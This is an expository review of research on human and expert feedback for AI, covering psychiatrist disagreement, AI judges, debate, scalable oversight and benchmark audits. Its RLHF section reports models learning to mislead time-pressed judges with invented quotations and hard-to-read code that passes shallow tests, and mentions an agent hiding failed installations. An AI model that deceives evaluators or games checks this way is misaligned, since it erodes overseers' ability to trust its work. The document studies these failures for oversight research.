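Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts agree more than crowdworkers in mental health, where a bad answer can do serious harm. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user with a drinking problem mentioned only that his after-work routine had become more elaborate. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered every message, producing 360 answers.

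Three certified psychiatrists with four, eight and 13 years of clinical experience rated each answer on eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing where their ratings differed. They didn't know which model wrote each answer.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Mean rating by A | By B | By C |
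|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
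| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A single psychiatrist's ratings were unreliable on all eight qualities by the usual rule of thumb. Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four of them and lowest for boundaries, at −0.203.

These figures make the psychiatrists' disagreement look larger than it was. On average, the three ratings of an answer were only about half a point from their mean. (Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 are on average 0.44 points from their mean, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 are 0.67 points from theirs.) Most answers also got high marks for safety, and such small variation between answers lowers the ICC. Much of the disagreement about boundaries arose because some psychiatrists were stricter than others. A constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist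 scored high, the others scored low, but the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive.

The study therefore applies less directly to RLHF than to safety classifiers, which sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable. A strict expert and a lenient one would put the cut-off in different places, even if they preferred the same answer in most pairs. Jafari and colleagues did not ask for comparisons, so the study does not show how often the psychiatrists would have chosen the same answer.

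Judges disagreed most on dangerous topics. The average distance from the mean was 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is only about 0.14 points, and comparing categories near opposite ends of a list of ten makes a significant result more likely.

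### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most answers that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could make someone close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, because the same advice could suit one community and be completely wrong for another.

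The clearest dispute was over boundaries. C gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C argued that a chatbot has no information about how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to, so it must state its limits clearly. A accepted answers that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues consider this a disagreement about values that clarification would not settle, but the wording of their rubric could also explain it. They defined a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends a doctor fits neither description. C may have focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation. If all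 three had been asked separately whether the answer included a statement that it came from an AI, they would probably have agreed, though they might still have disagreed about whether it should include one.

The harm ratings also complicate the account of three consistent outlooks. The paper describes C as seeing more potential harm than the others, but a 5 on the rubric's scale means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores indicate the least concern. The interviews also came after the ratings, and the choice blindness experiments found that people often sincerely give reasons that did not drive their choices.

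The study shows that qualified experts can differ systematically even with the same rubric and training, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree or how common each outlook is. Because each outlook was represented by only one person, its effect cannot be separated from that person's habits. Each psychiatrist also rated every answer only once, so some of the differences may come from individual raters being inconsistent. All three had trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels.

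Low agreement is not new in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues note that in trials of the American diagnostic manual published in 2013, chance-corrected agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though they were seeing real patients.

### Mistakes, values and instructions

Neither an agreement rate nor a fitted reward shows why people disagree, and different causes need different remedies. For example, 73% agreement could come from annotators who each independently pick the better answer 84% of the time, or from two camps, 84% and 16% of annotators, who always prefer opposite answers.

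If annotators disagree because they make independent mistakes, more labels help. With five annotators who are each right 84% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Bai and colleagues found a hint of such mistakes. Their largest reward model learned from crowdworkers but agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' errors.

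If people want different things, collecting more labels only measures their disagreement more precisely. For boundaries, averaging the ratings of about 32 psychiatrists would raise the reliability from 0.087 to 0.75, assuming they resembled the original three. Another 32 psychiatrists would then produce similar average scores, but the average might reflect a compromise that none of them would defend, such as a disclaimer too vague for C and unnecessary for A. In such cases, developers need to keep the different views separate and decide how to treat them. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start and storing their ratings under it. Giving more weight to annotators who usually agree with the majority would make the problem worse, because it treats a minority's values as mistakes.

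If annotators interpret instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. InstructGPT's annotators originally had to say whether an answer was potentially harmful, which required guessing how someone would use it. OpenAI replaced that question with more specific ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. But more specific instructions can also hide a disagreement about values, because whoever writes them settles it in advance.

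Developers can look for the cause of a disagreement by repeating some questions, asking annotators how they understood the instructions, and checking whether the same people consistently take the same side. A real dataset probably contains all three kinds of disagreement. C's ratings for boundaries may reflect both a strict view of what chatbots owe their users and a literal reading of the rubric.

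### AI judges calibrated on experts

Experts are too scarce and expensive to read every answer, so some companies use experts' judgements to build AI judges. Goldfarb and colleagues describe Forum AI's procedure, which they tested on answers about the news. They interview senior experts about real chatbot answers, turn the experts' reasons into written rules, and have other experts label a set of examples using these rules. They then adjust the AI judge until it reproduces these labels, and test it on examples it has not seen.

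The rules for political neutrality are a flowchart that first classifies the user's request and then applies a different standard to each type. For instance, when a user asks the model to argue for a position, doing so counts as neutral and refusing does not.

| Task | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge's score against the experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
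| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that are not neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge finds most examples of a category and rarely assigns the label wrongly. It is not corrected for chance, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

These experts agreed far more than the psychiatrists, but they only had to apply a definition of neutrality that someone else had already chosen. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could define neutrality differently. When experts disagree, a senior expert picks the final label. If the dispute seems to reflect a deeper difference of opinion, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The AI judge is trained on the final label without being told that it was disputed, although Goldfarb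 and colleagues plan to mark contested cases in future.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their calibrated judge with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own way of rating sources. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts on detecting bad sources was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. They conclude that a capable model alone cannot replace expert reasoning. But the agents had no access to the experts' rules or labels, so they lacked the experts' exact definition of a bad source. A fairer test would give an ordinary model the written rules. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the result.

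When Goldfarb and colleagues averaged the scores of all the sources in an answer, the correlation between the calibrated judge and the experts was only 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the uncalibrated agents. This weak correlation matters for training because a reward usually applies to a whole answer.

### Whose judgement should count

Developers already decide a great deal by choosing the annotators and writing the instructions. They are also responsible for the product and can keep its behaviour consistent. One objection to making them the judges is that a few people at a private company would then set the standards for everyone who uses the system. Goldfarb and colleagues add that companies cannot credibly assess their own products, just as they cannot audit their own accounts.

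Users have a strong claim to be the judges because the system is supposed to serve them. But the paying customer and the person in the conversation may want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. An answer can also satisfy the user but harm someone else, as when a chatbot helps write a convincing scam.

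The case for experts is strongest where they have learned from experience what works. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, which concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has stable patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a psychiatrist who rates a single chatbot answer never finds out what the user did next. Psychiatrist B made a similar point: "There's no blood test for a good response." Experts can still spot a dangerous dose or an outdated treatment, but their training gives them less authority over how openly a chatbot should discuss suicide, where patients also have relevant experience.

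Jafari and colleagues would therefore also consider the views of patients, carers and community health workers, though they expect this to increase disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. This might protect the low-income students in the college-admissions example, but somebody still has to decide which groups an answer affects and who can speak for them.

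Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The theory offers voting rules with known properties, so developers could choose one openly instead of adopting whichever rule their training method implies. One useful property is that adding a near-copy of an existing option does not change which kind of option wins. The Borda count lacks this property, which is why B could overtake A in the earlier example once a slightly worse version of B was on the list. This matters in practice because chatbots can produce any number of near-copies of an answer.

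Voting is a fair way to combine judgements only if the right people are voting on a sensible question. A majority vote would mostly correct mistakes about whether an answer contains a disclaimer, but it would overrule C on whether chatbots should give one.

Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by training different models for different groups, an option Ouyang and colleagues raise. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could rely on clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot choose the right clinicians in advance, because the next user may be casually looking for ways to cope with stress or may be in immediate danger.

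## Experiments with judges who could not do the task themselves

A psychiatrist can usually understand a chatbot's answer about depression, even if colleagues would rate it differently. But someone judging a long program, or a summary of a report they haven't read, may not be able to tell whether it is correct. Developers still train models on such judgements, hoping that judging work is easier than producing it.

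### When judging is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes of trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer 83 × 97 in seconds. Some ways of supervising advanced AI systems assume that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) mentions one in which developers train an AI judge on easy problems and then use it on harder ones.

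Judging work is no longer easier than doing it when no quick check can show whether the work is right. A judge can run a program on a few inputs, but a program that fails on 5% of inputs still passes three randomly chosen tests about 86% of the time. The judge would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Other work takes about as long to check as to do. A judge can read a one-page summary of a 300-page report in two minutes, but has to read the report to find out whether the summary leaves out anything important.

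Training can make judging even harder. Judges who can't check everything rely on signs of quality, such as cited sources, a confident tone or tidy code. These signs are useful as long as careful authors produce them more often than careless ones. A system rewarded for these signs can learn to produce them even when its work is poor.

### How experiments put the judge at a disadvantage

Researchers want to know how well people judge work that nobody fully understands, but with such work nobody could tell when the judges were wrong. They therefore choose tasks with known answers and put the judges at a disadvantage. They may hide the text that a question is about, set a time limit or recruit people who don't know the subject. They then compare the judgements with a *gold label*, the answer they treat as correct.

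Gold labels also come from people, and even answer keys written by experts contain errors. In QuALITY, a set of reading questions that several of these experiments use, three to five people without a time limit decided each correct answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, of which there are 34 on average.

A judge who has been weakened, for example by a time limit, is an imperfect substitute for one who can't follow the work, because only the first could have found the mistake with another hour. The experiments are most informative where both judges would rely on the same signs of quality.

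### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One small language model chose between two answers to each QuALITY question and argued for its choice, and another wrote a program for each APPS problem.

They trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories. The other used a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts.

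Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. The correlation between this reward and the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between the judges themselves.

Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 3,700 words. A judge reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of a story in three minutes.

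Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
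|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | General reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved more outputs after RLHF in all three settings, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

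The judges do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more skilfully than the original. Both made up evidence, but the original sometimes gave irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, and sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and one judge accepted the answer because of the statistics.

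The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

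Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

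### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument to be scored, but not the story. Without the story, they could not identify the correct answer, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

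The model in training did not receive much of each story either, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an AI model, to compare the full stories with the shortened ones. It estimated that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases.

A model that can't work out the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

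They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not process texts that long, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

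To find out which change mattered, they removed the story from the reward model's input and shortened the stories again, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so learning to answer correctly required the full story. In their repetition of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It no longer did, so that decline must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

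The re-examination also has important gaps, because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the original study, people's approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still learn to argue more convincingly, and testing whether this one did would require new human judges.

### The reply, and what remains of the result

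According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text, and that human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the full text either. They also argued that many developers have to shorten long inputs during training, and said they had never asked for deception or directly rewarded it.

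This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that knows less than it should, though the human judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. It is a weaker defence of shortening the story for the model in training. People worry about judges who know less than the system because the system could give the right answer but get a higher reward for a convincing wrong one. In most of these examples, though, the model could not have known the right answer. The paper also did not mention either restriction.

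The human judgements are still valid. People accepted wrong answers more often after the model's training, even though they were trying to find the mistakes and had money at stake. The reading experiments therefore show that a model can learn to mislead hurried judges when its reward depends on how an argument sounds and it lacks the information to answer correctly. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

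The flaws weaken the programming result less, but it is still less certain than it first appeared. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code regardless of what the judges thought of it. Nobody has repeated the experiment with these faults fixed. The reward also came from two easy tests rather than human feedback. Developers now often use tests as a reward, though, and a program can pass a small set without being correct.

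Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people. In theory, this is the same problem as in Lang and colleagues' example, where an agent hid its failed installations. It is still unclear how strong the effect is when developers have set up the training properly.

### Written critiques

One way to help judges is to show them a *critique*, a list of possible faults that another model has found in the work. The judge can then check specific claims instead of searching for faults unaided. For example, a judge might read a program for ten minutes without noticing that it crashes on an empty list, but could test for the crash in one minute if a critique mentioned it.

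Early experiments at OpenAI used critiques to help human judges. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) used critiques of summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites both as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but notes that critics can invent problems.

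Invented problems matter most when mistakes are rare. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 18 of the faulty programs and 16 of the 80 sound ones. A judge who trusts every objection will reject 34 programs, nearly half of which are sound. The critic saves the judge a lot of searching, but the judge still needs enough skill to tell real faults from invented ones.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Wen and colleagues write that most research on helping judges, except that of Saunders and colleagues, did not test the help on subtle, misleading errors, the kind judges most need help with.

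### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned to it. The early results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise, were mixed:

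- In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer QuALITY questions.
- Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.
- Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.
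- Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question themselves.

The hidden text probably makes the debaters' task easier. If one debater claims that a character left the house before the murder, the other can quote the sentence that puts him in the kitchen at the time. When both sides and the judge know the same facts, the dispute is about reasoning that the judge may not be able to follow.

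Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it gets only 50% accuracy. In practice, a person can ask a strong model for its best answer, and if the model is right 90% of the time, accepting its answers gives 90% accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used this tougher comparison, and the forms of help tested did not improve on letting people freely consult a strong model. According to the paper, no published test with human judges had shown such an improvement with a modern frontier model as the adviser.

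### Recent debates with human judges

Newer studies also ask people before the debate what they believe, which helps separate what they learned from what they already knew. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules).

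In both studies, AI systems argued the two sides. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate.

In the COVID-19 study, people who read a debate were right 70.1% of the time, about 10 points more than people who consulted a single adviser. The advantage was larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), who had more to correct.

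In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser. The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but because the group started below 50%, people who found the debate confusing and guessed would also have improved on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people answered by tossing a coin, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time.

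Results from another group make it more likely that reading a debate has a real benefit. Members of this group read the same kind of debate before discussing it with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, though this gain was not significant on its own after correcting for multiple tests. Discussion didn't improve accuracy further, and it was 62.2% afterward.

Combining separate judgements by vote worked better. When Carro and colleagues took the majority view of small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards, and to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so it helps only if the debate has brought them above 50% accuracy. The majority of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time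 if each is right 40% of the time.

More confident judgements were also more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on the high-confidence judgements, but would lose almost three quarters of the data and probably most of the difficult cases.

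AI judges benefited less from debates than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were weaker than the debaters by design, so the results don't show how the best models of 2026 would do as judges.

A stronger debater might also make the task harder for everyone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four games that test oversight, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

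### Dividing the work between people and an AI judge

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for cases in which people can still improve on the judgments of an AI that is better than they are overall. People researched 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models online and labeled each one accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge, which also searched the web, rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable ratings that matched the most common one.

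| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person at a time | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI judge | 87.7% |
| The AI judge, with people deciding when its confidence was 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, so using people's votes raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The method works because the AI judge's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because the sentences it found difficult were less difficult for people.

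When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. Search results and relevant quotations worked better at first, because they gave people something to check without telling them what to conclude. But as people got better at the task with practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested a verdict made their judgements worse.

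These results concern single sentences that a person can look up. The AI judge's confidence also has to be low when it is likely to be wrong, because no person will see a convincing falsehood that it accepts with high confidence.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some problems require more knowledge than any one person has. A cardiologist with a difficult case may not know what the patient has but can rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues call this *partitioned human supervision*, and they worked out how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

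Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is right. A yes gives the developer an ordinary label, and a no gives what Yin and colleagues call a *complementary label*, which rules out only that one answer.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions with complementary labels, and in ten cases it picks the answer that the specialist ruled out. Those ten answers are wrong, but the system will have made other mistakes too. Each question has three wrong answers, and the specialist ruled out one of them at random, so a mistake by the system matches the ruled-out answer a third of the time. Ten matches therefore imply about 30 mistakes, or an accuracy of about 70%.

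The general formula for K possible answers is:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option − (K − 2)

In the example, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. With 100 complementary labels, its standard error is about 9 points, compared with 4.6 points for 100 ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues show how many complementary labels give the same precision as one ordinary label:

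complementary labels needed per ordinary label = 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

This is about 3.9 for a system that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and 71 for one that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

On MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels put a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 92.67% on average, and the full answer key put it at 92.66%. But on financial reports from 16 industries, where the model did badly, complementary labels gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave more reliable estimates than either alone.

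Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. They had a program search for better ways to organise an agent's work, for example by changing how many times it checks an answer, and scored each design with these labels instead of correct answers. The designs it found did better than standard human-made ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. However, for each search method, the researchers tried two ways of calculating the score and reported the better one, which may overstate the improvement.

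No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the complementary labels from known answers, so every label was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies the effect of those mistakes on the estimate. Suppose specialists wrongly rule out the correct answer in five of 100 cases. A system with a true accuracy of 70% will then pick the ruled-out answer about 13 times instead of ten, so its estimated accuracy falls to 61%. A perfect system will pick it five times, so its estimated accuracy falls to 85%.

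The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, with one specialist for each. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. If a large online service fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in their part. A long essay or research plan has no such list, and a specialist who finds nothing wrong with their own part can't say whether the parts fit together.

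## Audits of expert checking on long and difficult work

Unlike the simulated specialists in Yin and colleagues' tests, real experts make mistakes, and audits give some idea of how many. In an audit, people recheck work that experts have already approved, usually with more time, more reviewers or better tools. That work can include the tests and answer keys used in automatic checking.

### Errors in tests that experts had approved

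SWE-bench is a set of programming problems that developers use to measure how well AI systems write software. Each problem pairs a bug report from a public software project with the tests that came with the project's own fix. The AI system gets the report and the code but not the tests, and solves the problem if its changes pass all of them.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers checked each problem independently, and the company published the 500 that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified.

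OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required the solution to be written in one specific way. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

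OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, where tests that reject correct solutions were most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 problems are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models appear to succeed on those problems and they would not be listed as frequent failures.

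Models can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, the company later found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken too.

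The audit of FrontierMath covered the whole benchmark. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. It released the corrected set in June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which is 42% of the original 350. The rate was 38% in the hardest tier and 43% in the rest.

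Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. So the errors had mostly taken away points that models deserved. That does little harm when people only want to know which model is better, but in training, a similar answer key would penalise a model for correct answers.

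Three engineers could all approve an overly strict test because the official solution passes it, and to notice the fault they have to imagine a different correct solution. By 2026, AI systems had attempted these problems thousands of times, which gave the auditors a list of suspicious cases and examples of correct solutions that the tests had rejected.

### Researchers as judges of AI research

Open-ended research has no answer key, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for judges who knew as much as possible about the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

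The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, dense writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's input data and then concluded that no method of that type could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but they were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they might have preferred their own approach, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the papers' faults were so plain that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. For the same reason, the study can't show whether these experts would notice a subtle error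 in a good paper.

The agents also got feedback from AI reviewers, which named many of the same faults. But these reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

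Most research is checked much less thoroughly. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepted 25 of 100 papers, and 12 or 13 were on both lists, they would agree on about 75% of the papers. They would agree on 62.5% by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.33.

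### Why one panel agreed and another did not

In two studies from June 2026, experts judged AI-generated research without knowing which system had produced it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, had agents plan and analyse a search for genes that predict how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy.

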